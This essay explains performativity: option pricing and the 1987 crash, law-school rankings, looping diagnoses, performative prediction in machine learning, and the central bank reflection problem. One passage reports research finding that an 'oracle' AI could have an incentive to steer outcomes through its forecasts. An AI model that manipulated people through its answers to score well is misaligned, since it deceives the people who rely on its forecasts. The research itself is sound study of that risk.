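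The model also made options respectable. One regulator had compared them to marijuana and thalidomide, and many people thought of them as gambling. The exchange's lawyer recalled that after Black and Scholes he never heard the word "gambling" applied to options again. In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), MacKenzie and his colleague Yuval Millo concluded that the theory succeeded because markets changed to suit its assumptions and because traders used it to hunt for mispriced options, not because it discovered price patterns that already existed.

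### The crash of 1987

A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, so it protects an investor against a fall in price. Puts are expensive, but in 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that investors could get similar protection by trading as the Black-Scholes model prescribed. A business called portfolio insurance grew out of this.

Suppose the share in the earlier example moves by $10 on each of two days, and an investor who owns one share wants protection against its price falling below $100. She sells half of it at once. If the price rises to $110 on the first day, she buys the half back, and if it falls to $90, she sells the other half. Either way, she ends up with at least $95, the same as if she had paid $5 for a put. But her protection depends on being able to sell at $90. If many investors follow the same plan, a fall in the price makes them all sell, which lowers the price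 further and makes them sell again.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall ever. The portfolio insurers did most of their selling in S&P 500 futures, which fell by 29%. Under the model's assumptions about share prices, a fall of that size had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Leland's futures trader warned that making every sale the method required would drive prices to zero.

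MacKenzie and Bamford consider this a probable case of counterperformativity, but concede that nobody knows how much of the crash portfolio insurance caused. The economist Richard Roll found in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988) that share prices had fallen that month in all 23 countries he examined, and in most of them few investors used such techniques. Portfolio insurance could still have made American share prices fall faster and further.

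The flat line disappeared after the crash and has not returned. Options that pay out in a severe fall now usually cost more than the model implies, a pattern traders call the volatility skew. Traders still use the model's method and vocabulary, but they have altered the model in many ways and seldom use the original as a direct guide to prices.

MacKenzie and Bamford find a different kind of counterperformativity in the banking crisis of 2007–08. Credit-rating agencies gave banks their software for rating packages of loans. Banks could then search for the highest-return package that would still earn a top rating, which was usually the riskiest, another example of Goodhart's law. In 2006, Standard & Poor's had assumed default rates for securities backed by subprime mortgages that were defensible given past experience, but the actual rates were about a hundred times higher.

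People can also use the effect deliberately. To make a disaster less likely, the clearing house that guarantees all exchange-traded options in the United States adopted a model in which extreme price movements are common. A clearing house that expects such movements can demand larger deposits from traders, which makes one trader's losses less likely to cause others to fail.

### Rankings and diagnoses

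A measurer can have such effects without a sophisticated theory. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools every year. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed well over a hundred law-school administrators and professors about the rankings' effects, and also spoke to prospective students. At the time, reputation surveys made up 40% of a school's score. The rest came from its admissions selectivity, its graduates' success in finding jobs, and its resources.

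One of the two main mechanisms Espeland and Sauder identified is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose two schools are equally good, but one ranks a few places higher by luck. Applicants with high test scores tend to choose that school, which makes it more selective and raises its score the next year. The lawyers and academics who fill in the reputation surveys know little about most schools, so they may fall back on last year's ranking. After several years, the two schools may really differ.

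The other mechanism is commensuration, the conversion of unlike qualities into a single number. A school that trains local students for small practices and one that trains corporate lawyers used to be different kinds of school, but on a single scale one is worse than the other. Administrators began to judge their own schools on that scale, so they moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores, and sent glossy brochures to the people who might fill in the surveys. Some schools also gamed the numbers through tactics such as moving students with low scores into part-time programmes that the ranking ignored, or giving their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs.

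Gaming made the ranking less accurate, but a school that truly became more selective came to fit the magazine's idea of a good school, so the same ranking had both kinds of effect. Interviews are better evidence of how administrators explained their decisions than of what they would have done without a ranking. Still, a statistical study by Sauder and Ryon Lancaster also found that changes in rank affected where students applied. Leaving the ranking is also difficult. When Yale and Harvard stopped cooperating in 2022, the magazine kept ranking them using public data.

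School administrators can discuss and resent a ranking while complying with it. The philosopher Ian Hacking studied cases where a classification changes how people understand themselves. In what he called the looping effect, experts define a kind of person, people who learn they belong to it begin to behave and feel differently, and the experts then have to revise the definition.

Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. *Making Up People* (2006) recounts that a few striking cases appeared around 1970 and psychiatrists began to diagnose many more. Early patients typically had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and having many personalities became part of the standard picture of the disorder, which therapists and new patients then learned. Doctors may have missed cases before, so better detection might explain some of the growth in patients, but it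 is much harder to see how it could explain the growth in personalities per patient. Hacking did not conclude that the patients were pretending, and their distress could be real even if its form came partly from the diagnosis.

### Whether the theory became true or was true already

The philosopher Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that this use of the term has very little to do with Austin. Saying "I promise" is making the promise, not causing it. Publishing a formula for option prices affects those prices only through ordinary cause and effect, as people learn the formula, believe in it, program it and trade on it. Mäki argues that if this counts as performing, then physics performs bridges, since engineers use physics to build them.

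Mäki is right about this, and MacKenzie and Bamford accept that the effects they describe are causal. The distinction also affects what evidence a claim needs. The magazine's announcement that a school is fifth makes it fifth in the ranking, just as a vow makes a marriage, but does not make it the fifth-best school. Anyone who claims that the ranking later made it the fifth-best is making a causal claim and needs evidence of what would have happened without the ranking.

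Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, argues that the Black-Scholes model never became self-fulfilling, and that the crash proves the financial world never matched the theory behind it. Much of the dispute is about what has to come true for a model to count as self-fulfilling. The model's assumption about how share prices move was wrong in 1973 and stayed wrong however many traders used the formula, as MacKenzie agrees. But option prices moved much closer to the formula for about a decade. Barnesian performativity only requires the world to become more like the model, so the case still qualifies if traders' use of the model caused the change. By contrast, Healy notes that the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of share returns, came into wide use without fitting the data any better as a result.

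Another, simpler explanation for the improved fit is that the formula was correct and traders gradually learned this. MacKenzie replies that a formula that was simply correct would not have stopped fitting in 1987. That failure shows that the formula was not correct for all time, but it doesn't show that traders' use of it produced the earlier fit. Perhaps traders learned in the 1970s that the formula was roughly right, and in 1987 that it badly understated the risk of a crash.

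MacKenzie himself denies that traders could have made just any formula true by using it. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled every price, and traders had adopted the result, buyers would have steadily lost money while other traders profited by selling to them, so the error could not have lasted. Healy concludes from this that the formula was a real discovery that also changed the market, as a clever new tactic changes a sport. This seems roughly right, but it leaves open how much of the formula's fit with prices came from the discovery and how much from the change.

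One way to find out is to look at people who had never heard of the theory, as Mixon (2009) did in *Option markets and implied volatility*, using American option prices from the 1870s. Options then were far more expensive than the model implies. For a share with a volatility of 30%, he estimates that the typical option then had an implied volatility of 54%, compared with 36% in the early 2000s. He also found a volatility skew in the 1870s, a century before the formula existed.

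Mixon examined the timing of the change using options on McDonald's shares from 1971 to 1990. Before the Chicago exchange opened, the options' implied volatility exceeded the share's actual volatility by an average of 16.2 percentage points. Afterwards the gap averaged 1.2 points, and most of the fall came very soon after the opening. The exchange had replaced one-off deals through brokers with standard contracts that professionals competed to buy and sell, which would tend to lower prices regardless of theory. Mixon attributes most of the fall to the exchange, though he still thinks Barnesian performativity occurred. His evidence on timing comes from a single company, and because the formula was published in the same year that the exchange opened, dates alone cannot fully separate their effects.

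On this evidence, the general fall in option prices probably owed more to the exchange than to the formula. The flat line is a better candidate for performativity. Option prices were skewed in the 1870s, before the model existed. They came close to the flat line while traders were using Black's sheets to remove discrepancies, and became skewed again after the crash made traders distrust the model's assumptions. One would expect this sequence if traders' use of the model had flattened the line. The evidence would be stronger if some exchanges had adopted the model years before others and their lines had flattened first, or if traders somewhere had adopted a rival formula and prices had moved towards it instead.

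The formula fitted prices from 1976 to 1986 well, but an economist who had only those prices could not have told whether it had been right from the start or traders had pushed prices towards it. A good fit after people adopt a description is therefore weak evidence that the description was right beforehand.

A badly wrong options formula at least cost traders money, because someone with a better one could profit from their mistakes. Nobody can profit this way from a mistaken ranking of law schools. A dean who thinks the magazine gives too much weight to test scores, and acts on that belief, is likely to lose applicants and money to schools that accept the magazine's weighting. A ranking can therefore probably move far from what people originally meant by a good school and still look more accurate every year.

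## Forecasts that affect their own outcomes

A ranking of law schools can look more accurate as the schools adapt to it. In 1928, Morgenstern had expected the opposite, that people would react to a published forecast and so make it wrong. Three scholars answered him mathematically in 1954. Since 2020, computer scientists have extended that answer to models that make predictions about many people and then learn from what those people do.

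### When an accurate public forecast exists

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which can't affect the outcome because nobody hears of them, from public forecasts, which can. They asked whether a public forecast could come true even though people react to it. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which can attract voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). All three concluded that an accurate public forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

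Suppose an office publishes a forecast of election turnout. Actual turnout cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. So if turnout changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, it must equal the forecast for at least one value, which is called a fixed point.

The argument fails if a small change in the forecast can make turnout jump. Suppose many people vote only if they think few others will, so that turnout is 60% when the forecast is below 50% and 40% otherwise. Any forecast the office publishes will then be wrong by at least 10 points, because a forecast below 50% will be too low and a forecast of 50% or more will be too high.

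A million voters are unlikely to all change their minds at the same number. If turnout instead falls steadily from 60% to 40% as the forecast rises from 45% to 55%, a forecast of 50% is exactly right. But institutions often create jumps by using cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A tiny change in the prediction can make a large difference to the pupil.

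The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the accurate forecast. The obvious method, publishing the last turnout as the next forecast, can fail. Suppose turnout falls steadily as the forecast rises, and the office starts with a forecast of 49%, one point below the accurate forecast of 50%. Turnout will be 52%, 46%, 58% and 40%, and will then alternate between 60% and 40% forever.

When a forecast affects its own outcome, more than one forecast can be accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who use the forecast to help decide whether to withdraw their money. In this example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. If the newspaper keeps revising its forecast to match the true chance of a run, the forecast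 will settle at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. Both final forecasts are accurate, but a run is nine times as likely in the second case. The starting forecast therefore matters a great deal to depositors, but they could not learn this by checking the final forecast's accuracy.

### Stable models and optimal models

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt set out a general framework for the problem, called performative prediction, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain in their survey. It differs from ordinary machine learning in that the data depend on the model. D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once the predictions of model θ are in use, and Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on data from D.

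"The best model" can now mean two things:

- A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces. No other model has a lower error on D(θ).
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that it would itself produce. It minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Developers usually cope with a changing world by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the latest data, putting it into use, and repeating. If retraining settles down, it settles on a stable model, because refitting a stable model to its own data gives the same model again. The 2020 paper proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

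sensitivity < strong convexity ÷ smoothness

Sensitivity is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Strong convexity describes how sharply the error rises as a model moves away from the best fit. Smoothness describes how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the error, so a high value, despite the name, means that the slope can change a lot. When the condition holds, each round of retraining changes the model by less than the round before. The sensitivity times the smoothness, divided by the strong convexity, is the largest fraction of the model's distance from the point where retraining stops changing it that can remain after each round.

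### A worked example

Suppose a town's health office publishes a forecast θ of the chance that a resident will get a flu vaccination this winter. Residents are more likely to get one if they expect others to, and the actual chance is 0.3 + 0.5θ.

If the office starts with a forecast of 0, 30% of residents get vaccinated. The best fit to those data is 0.3, and publishing 0.3 raises the vaccination rate to 45%. Publishing 0.45 raises it to 52.5%, and the next forecast raises it to about 56%. The gap between the forecast and the actual rate halves every year, and the forecast settles at the stable forecast of 0.6, where 60% of residents get vaccinated.

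The convergence condition gives the same result. A change of 1 in the forecast changes the vaccination rate by 0.5, so the sensitivity is 0.5. If the office measures error as the squared difference between forecast and outcome, strong convexity and smoothness are equal, which makes the limit on sensitivity 1. In the example where turnout fell steadily, each extra point in the forecast lowered turnout by two points, so the sensitivity was 2 and retraining failed.

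To find the optimal forecast, count each outcome as 1 if the resident gets vaccinated and 0 if not. The expected squared error is

(0.3 + 0.5θ)(1 − θ)² + (0.7 − 0.5θ)θ² = 0.30 − 0.10θ

The error falls steadily as the forecast rises to θ = 1. Part of the error comes from chance, because even someone who knows the true vaccination rate cannot tell which residents will get vaccinated. The rest comes from miscalibration, the gap between the forecast and the true rate.

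| Forecast | Vaccination rate | Error from chance | Error from miscalibration | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The stable forecast of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated and has an error of 0.24. A forecast of 1 overstates the vaccination rate, since only 80% of residents then get vaccinated, but its error is only 0.20. Its error is lower because residents' behavior is more predictable when 80% of them get vaccinated than when 60% do.

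This could not happen in the turnout example, where the forecast exactly determined the single number being predicted. An accurate forecast therefore had no error, and no other forecast could do better. Stable and optimal forecasts differ when even the best description of the current data leaves some error, as it nearly always does in predictions about individuals.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of reducing error by splitting the error of a new model θ into two parts. If φ is the model now in use, then

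Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term on the right is the new model's error on today's data. Learning reduces this term and is the only kind of improvement that ordinary machine learning considers. Steering means reducing the bracket, which is the change in error that comes from moving people to a new pattern of behaviour.

Suppose the health office changes its forecast from 0.6 to 1. With 60% of residents vaccinated, the new forecast fits today's data worse, raising the error from 0.24 to 0.40. But it also raises the vaccination rate to 80%, which reduces the error to 0.20, lower than before the change.

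In this case the steering probably does residents some good. The error measure doesn't include that benefit, so the same forecast would score best if θ were the predicted chance that a pupil drops out of school.

An office that only retrains still influences people. Retraining raised the vaccination rate from 30% to 60%, although at each step the office only reported last year's figure as accurately as it could. The steering office instead chooses forecasts for their effect on people, either directly or through a procedure for minimising error.

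Checking calibration can expose steering, but it fails when more than one forecast would be accurate. An office that forecasts 1 every year while a fifth of residents stay at home is visibly wrong, and people may stop believing it, which would weaken its influence. In the bank-run example, however, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The expected squared error is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 10% or 90%, so a newspaper that wanted a low error could forecast 10% or 90%, keep depositors there, and be perfectly calibrated.

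Changing how forecasts are scored doesn't solve the problem in general. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error, a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome always does best by reporting exactly what she believes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every such rule there are cases in which the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate, even though exactly one accurate forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people respond, and leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. In simulations with squared error, the best-scoring forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

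For yes-or-no questions, if the forecaster's influence is limited, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. They were studying "oracle" AI, a proposed kind of system that would only answer questions. It would supposedly be safer for that reason, but it could still have an incentive to influence the world through its answers. They found that methods such as repeated retraining lead to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts instead, because these methods reward a good fit to the current data without accounting for the forecast's effect on those data. So whether a forecaster steers the outcome depends a lot on how its developers train it, even when the error measure is the same.

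### How much a forecaster can steer

Morgenstern noticed that a monopoly forecaster affects events more than one of several competing forecasters does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this influence called performative power. Calculating it requires a list of actions a firm could take, such as changes to its algorithm, and a way to measure the difference between two sets of data about a person. For each action, one calculates how much it would change each person's data and averages the results over everybody. Performative power is the largest of these averages.

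When the health office publishes its stable forecast of 0.6, each resident has a 0.6 chance of being vaccinated. Publishing 1 instead would raise that chance by 0.2, to 0.8, and publishing 0 would lower it by 0.3, to 0.3. If the shift is measured as the change in this chance, the office's performative power is the larger of the two changes, 0.3. It would be 0 if residents ignored the forecast. The figure depends on the list of actions available to the office, and would probably be higher if the office could also send reminders or run the clinics.

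Performative power limits how much a forecaster can gain by steering, and a forecaster with none can gain only by learning. In the simple market model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review, a monopoly has the most power, and being able to personalise predictions gives a firm more. Two firms that offer identical services have none, because users would leave a firm that tried to steer them. An official forecaster often has no such rival. Researchers have started to measure performative power in online experiments, since it is easier to measure on a website than across a whole society.

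### When the stable forecast is the worst one

In the vaccination example, the stable forecast was slightly worse than the best one, but a stable forecast can be much worse. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that the only stable model can have the highest error of all the available models, even when retraining reliably leads to that model.

To see how, suppose residents in the example respond more strongly, so that the chance of vaccination is 0.1 + 0.8θ. The only accurate forecast is then 0.5, but its expected squared error, 0.25, is the highest of any forecast. The error is lowest, at 0.10, for forecasts of 0 and 1, which produce vaccination rates of 10% and 90%.

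The sensitivity is now 0.8, still below the limit of 1, so retraining still converges. An office that begins with a forecast of 0 publishes 0.1 the next year and 0.18 the year after. Its error in predicting residents rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and then to 0.19, although each new forecast is the best fit to the latest data. The error keeps rising until the forecast settles at 0.5, which is little better than tossing a coin.

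Miller and colleagues showed that this can happen once the sensitivity is more than half the limit for retraining. The choice between the stable and optimal models matters mainly when an office has strong influence, because the two are usually close together when people respond only weakly. An office with little influence can therefore retrain without worrying much about the difference.

Calling the forecast of 0.5 the worst may seem odd, since it is the only honest one. Its error is high because the residents really do differ, with half getting vaccinated and half not. An authority that judged itself by its error alone would see that variety as a defect to remove. Someone who wants to know what residents would do without much pressure either way might well prefer an accurate forecast with a high error to a population that has become easy to predict.

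### Finding a stable model

When people respond strongly to a model, retraining may fail to find a stable one, and other methods are unlikely to find one efficiently in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once the sensitivity passes the limit for retraining, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player would gain by departing alone. Computer scientists know no efficient general method for finding Nash equilibria, and most doubt that such a method exists. Finding a stable model remains hard even if the error is squared error and the data shift linearly with the model. In the worst case, any method that works by refitting models needs exponentially many refits.

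The difficulty comes from models with many parameters. An office that forecasts a single number, such as turnout, can raise its forecast when turnout exceeds it and lower it when turnout falls short, taking smaller steps each time. When a model has thousands of parameters that affect one another, there is no such simple rule for adjusting them.

Farina and Perdomo avoided the problem by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. They made no assumption about how people respond, so a small change in the model may change the response abruptly. The forecaster can use any "no-regret" method, whose average error over time ends up close to that of the best single model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo proved that a random choice among all the models the method has produced is stable on average, meaning that no single model would have had a noticeably lower error on the data that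 this mixture of models generated.

The original turnout example, in which no accurate forecast exists, shows how this works. If an office always publishes the latest turnout as its forecast, its forecasts swing between 60% and 40%. Suppose it publishes the average of all past turnouts instead. After turnouts of 60% and 40%, it forecasts 50%, and turnout is 40%. Its next forecast is about 47%, and turnout is 60%. Over the years, the forecasts approach 50%, with about half of them just below it, and turnout averages 50%.

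This is an advance, but the guarantee is limited. In the long run, the averages match, but every forecast is still wrong by about 10 points because turnout in any one year is either 60% or 40%. The mixture is stable because a constant forecast of 50% would have done no better on the same data, which is a modest standard.

The method also has to deploy many models along the way, and each one affects people. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a method that needs exponentially fewer deployments.

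### Why accurate forecasts leave the cause open

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a forecaster can check whether a model is stable by refitting it using only data collected while it was in use and seeing whether it changes. To check whether the model is optimal, the forecaster would need to know how people would have behaved under every other model, which those data don't include.

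The same gap prevents a forecaster from learning how much influence it has had. Suppose a resident's chance of vaccination is 0.3 + 0.5θ in one town, as before, and always 0.6 in another, where residents ignore the forecast. Both health offices publish 0.6 every year, and about 60% of residents get vaccinated in both towns. A forecast of 0 would have halved the vaccination rate in the first town, but the offices could not distinguish the towns even with another century of such records or a perfect survey of who got vaccinated.

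Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that much stricter tests can fail too. He proved that a forecaster that may randomise can pass a very wide range of statistical checks, including checks on different groups of people, however people respond to its forecasts. Somebody who saw only the forecasts and the outcomes might conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence. Yet in one of his examples such a forecaster has an error of 0.25, the worst possible, while a forecast of 0 or 1 would have changed people's behaviour enough to reduce the error to 0.01.

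Detailed information about individuals may not be enough to show how a prediction affects its outcome. Suppose a bank's model predicts each applicant's risk of default from income and credit history, and the bank charges riskier applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Applicants with the same income and history always get the same prediction, so the bank never observes how they would have fared with a different prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that in this situation the data cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the applicant's circumstances without further assumptions. Random variation in the predictions would make it possible to separate the two effects. A sharp cutoff that treats nearly identical applicants differently would also make this possible,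 under some assumptions.

The health offices could find out which town they are in by publishing a different number. If both published 0.8 for a year, the vaccination rate would rise to 70% in the first town and stay at 60% in the second. But an office with a stable forecast has no obvious reason to try this. Its forecast matches the data, so refitting changes nothing, and it has good reason to think that a forecast of 0.8 would be wrong.

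## When an authority reads signals that anticipate its own decisions

The residents in the vaccination example reacted to a forecast the health office had already published, whereas bond traders try to predict a central bank's next interest-rate decision. These decisions move bond prices, so a trader who foresees one can profit from it. The central bank also studies bond prices to learn what traders know about the economy. If the traders are mostly guessing what the bank will do, the bank learns little from their prices that it didn't already know, a loss of information called the reflection problem.

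### The monkey and the mirror

The name goes back to the American economist Paul Samuelson, who spoke at a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston conference in 1994. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve (the American central bank, or Fed), would say he had to do one thing or another to be in accord with the bond market. In *Panel Discussion*, Samuelson compared him to a monkey that sees a mirror for the first time and thinks it can learn something from the other monkey's reactions. The bond investors Greenspan was watching were worried about inflation because they had heard that the Fed was worried about it.

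Samuelson knew traders who, for a time, dreaded the Fed's weekly money-supply figures and sold bonds when the number was higher than expected. They sold because they thought, somewhat wrongly, that the Fed believed the monetarist theory behind the figures, though they did not believe it themselves.

He also doubted that most traders had any independent judgment about inflation. If he was right, their guessing about the bank's decisions hides nothing, because they have no knowledge to reveal. The problem is more serious if traders know things the bank doesn't, for example that truck orders have fallen sharply, and the guessing keeps this knowledge out of prices.

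### A model of the problem

Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, modelled this second possibility. The state of the economy is a number θ, which one can think of as the interest rate the economy needs. The central bank wants its action r to equal θ. Nobody observes θ directly, but there are three kinds of evidence about it:

- Each trader has a private signal x, with precision β.
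- All traders see the same public signal y, with precision α. Morris and Shin describe it as the conventional wisdom or fashionable story in the market.
- The bank has its own signal z, such as an unpublished survey, with precision γ.

Precision is 1 divided by the variance of a signal's error, so a higher number means a more accurate signal.

Each trader places a bet, which should be close both to the bank's action and to θ. The weight on matching the bank is w, and the weight on matching θ is 1 − w. Morris and Shin are mainly interested in cases where w is close to 1. The bank observes the average bet, a, and follows the rule

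r = λa + (1 − λ)z

where λ is the weight it gives to the market.

A trader's bet is ξx + (1 − ξ)y, where ξ is the weight she puts on her private signal x rather than the shared signal y. With a great many traders, the errors in the private signals cancel out, but the error in y remains because everyone shares it. The average bet is therefore ξθ + (1 − ξ)y, and the higher ξ is, the more the market reveals about the economy.

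To find ξ, start with what a trader wants. Her best bet gives a weight of wλ to her estimate of the average bet and 1 − wλ to her estimate of θ. In estimating θ, she gives her private signal a weight of β ÷ (α + β). In estimating the average bet she gives it only ξ times as much, because she knows that other traders are leaning on y too. If everyone reasons this way, the only consistent weight is

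ξ = β(1 − wλ) / (α + β(1 − wλ))

When the bank ignores the market, λ is 0 and ξ is β ÷ (α + β), the weight that gives the best estimate of θ. As λ rises, the bank's action depends more on the average bet, so each trader has more reason to predict what the others will do. The public signal is especially useful for this because all the traders have seen it. The formula shows that traders act as if the precision of their private signals had fallen from β to β(1 − wλ), although the actual precision is unchanged.

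Morris and Shin work through a case where w, α and γ are all 1 and β is 2. If a trader's private signal points to an interest rate of 5% and the story in the market points to 2%, her best estimate of θ, the rate the economy needs, is 4%. She bets 4% if the bank ignores the market, 3.5% if λ is 0.5, and 2.5% if λ is 0.9, although her estimate of θ stays at 4%.

The bank's expected squared error is λ²(1 − ξ)²/α + (1 − λ)²/γ, which gives the following results.

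| Bank's weight on the market (λ) | Traders' weight on private signals (ξ) | Bank's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 1.00 |

A bank that relies almost entirely on the market does about as badly as one that ignores it, because the market then reflects only public information. If traders cared only about the economy, ξ would stay at 0.67 whatever the bank did, and a bank that gave the market a weight of 0.9 would have an error of only 0.10. A bank that chooses 0.9 because it wrongly assumes traders will not react has an error of 0.57.

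### Why commitment preserves information

The best weight in the table for the bank to give the market is 0.63, but the bank can use it only if it commits in advance and traders believe the commitment. Traders then put a weight of 0.42 on their private signals. Once they have placed their bets, the market is informative enough that the bank would do better to abandon that commitment and give the market a weight of about 0.75.

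Traders who expect the bank to give in to this temptation will give more weight to the public story. That makes the market less informative, which reduces the weight the bank wants to give it. Without commitment, the bank still relies more on the market and learns less from it than it would with commitment, and the two sides settle at a λ of 0.71 and a ξ of 0.36.

Commitment helps because traders respond to the weight they expect the bank to give their bets, and a bank that chooses the weight afterwards ignores this response. But commitment only reduces the error from 0.29 to 0.27, compared with the 0.10 possible when traders don't care what the bank does. It also requires the bank to underuse good evidence, a promise that may be hard to keep in a crisis.

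The bank's choice of commitment also matters. A credible announcement that λ will be 0.9 would leave this bank worse off than no commitment, even though Lucas favoured announced rules because they make people's responses easier to predict.

### Missing and multiple equilibria

In Morris and Shin's model, the bank and the traders always reach some equilibrium, in which each side's conduct makes sense given the other's. Other models may have no equilibrium. Suppose a central bank wants inflation of 2%, and raises interest rates until private forecasters predict exactly 2%. Then a shock hits that will push inflation to 5% unless the bank acts. If forecasters predict 5%, the bank acts, inflation comes in at 2%, and the forecast is wrong. If they anticipate the bank's response and predict 2%, the bank sees no reason to act, and inflation is 5%.

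A gentler response restores a fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays accurate after the bank reacts to it. Suppose inflation would be 5% if the bank did nothing. If the bank lowers inflation by one point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 2%, a forecast of 3.5% will be accurate. If it lowers inflation by nine points for every point, the accurate forecast is 2.3%. Inflation is then closer to the target, but the forecast gives little sign that it would otherwise have been 5%, and a forecast error of 0.2 points would move inflation by 1.8 points.

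Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed in a much fuller model that strictly targeting private forecasts typically leaves no equilibrium, and that policies close to it are likely to have undesirable properties. More general rules based on forecasts are especially likely to have many equilibria. They concluded that private forecasts may be useful, but a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

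Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, studied a similar difficulty with decisions such as whether to replace a chief executive. In a simplified version, replacing the chief executive adds $20 million to a firm's value. The board finds replacing a chief executive unpleasant, so it wants to do so only if the firm would otherwise be worth less than $100 million. A firm worth $90 million under its present chief executive will trade at $110 million, because traders expect a replacement. A firm worth $110 million will also trade at $110 million, because traders don't expect one. The board should act only in the first case, but it can't tell from the price which case it is in.

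What happens next depends on the board's own information:

- If its own estimate of the firm's value is never far wrong, it can tell a $90 million firm from a $110 million one and make the right decision. This is the only equilibrium.
- If its estimate can be wrong by nearly $10 million, that equilibrium still exists, but there may be others in which the board replaces too many chief executives.
- If its estimate can be wrong by more than $10 million, there is no equilibrium. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trading, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for some firms because they would lose money.

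The extra equilibria arise because traders' expectations are self-fulfilling. Suppose traders think the board has a 50% chance of replacing the chief executive of a $105 million firm. The firm's price will be $115 million, the same as that of a $95 million firm whose chief executive is certain to be replaced. Because the two firms are only $10 million apart, a board that could distinguish a $90 million firm from a $110 million one may still confuse them. It will then sometimes replace the wrong chief executive, as traders expected.

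Traders in this model know the firm's value exactly, but a board with poor information still can't learn it from the price. There is some evidence from banking that prices anticipate intervention. Bond and colleagues cite a finding that the price of weaker American banks' debt rose after supervisors gave them an unexpectedly poor rating. Presumably investors expected the supervisors to step in.

Commitment helps less here. A board can ensure that an equilibrium exists by committing to a rule based only on the share price. But each price must then correspond to a single value of the firm, which requires the board to make decisions it doesn't like over a range of values at least $20 million wide.

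Traders may also stop bringing their knowledge to the market. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, argue that speculators may have less incentive to trade on what they know if the government learns from prices. Someone who discovers that a bank is in trouble can usually profit by betting against it, but the profit disappears if the fall in price prompts a rescue.

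### Separating knowledge from guesses

The reflection problem would nearly vanish if the authority could measure what people expect of it and subtract that, as Morris and Shin point out about their own model. They assume that the bank can't respond to the public story, y, because market stories come and go faster than the bank makes monetary policy. A bank that could respond to y could give the market a weight above 1 and y a negative weight.

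In the numerical example, suppose the bank announces a rule that is almost 1.5a − 0.5y. If θ is 5% and the public story points to 2%, the average bet will be 4%, and 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 recovers the 5%. Traders now expect the bank to get θ right, so their best bet is their best estimate of θ. Morris and Shin analysed a version in which the public information is a belief all traders start with, and found that the bank can make its error as small as it likes but not zero. The bank has to keep a little weight on its own survey, because otherwise nothing would tie the bets to the economy and the equilibrium would be indeterminate. With a weight of 0.1 on the survey, the expected squared error in the example would be 0.01, compared with 0.27 for the best rule that ignores y.

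Morris and Shin don't consider this a realistic policy. A real market has many overlapping stories, and the bank would need to know which one traders were following and how closely.

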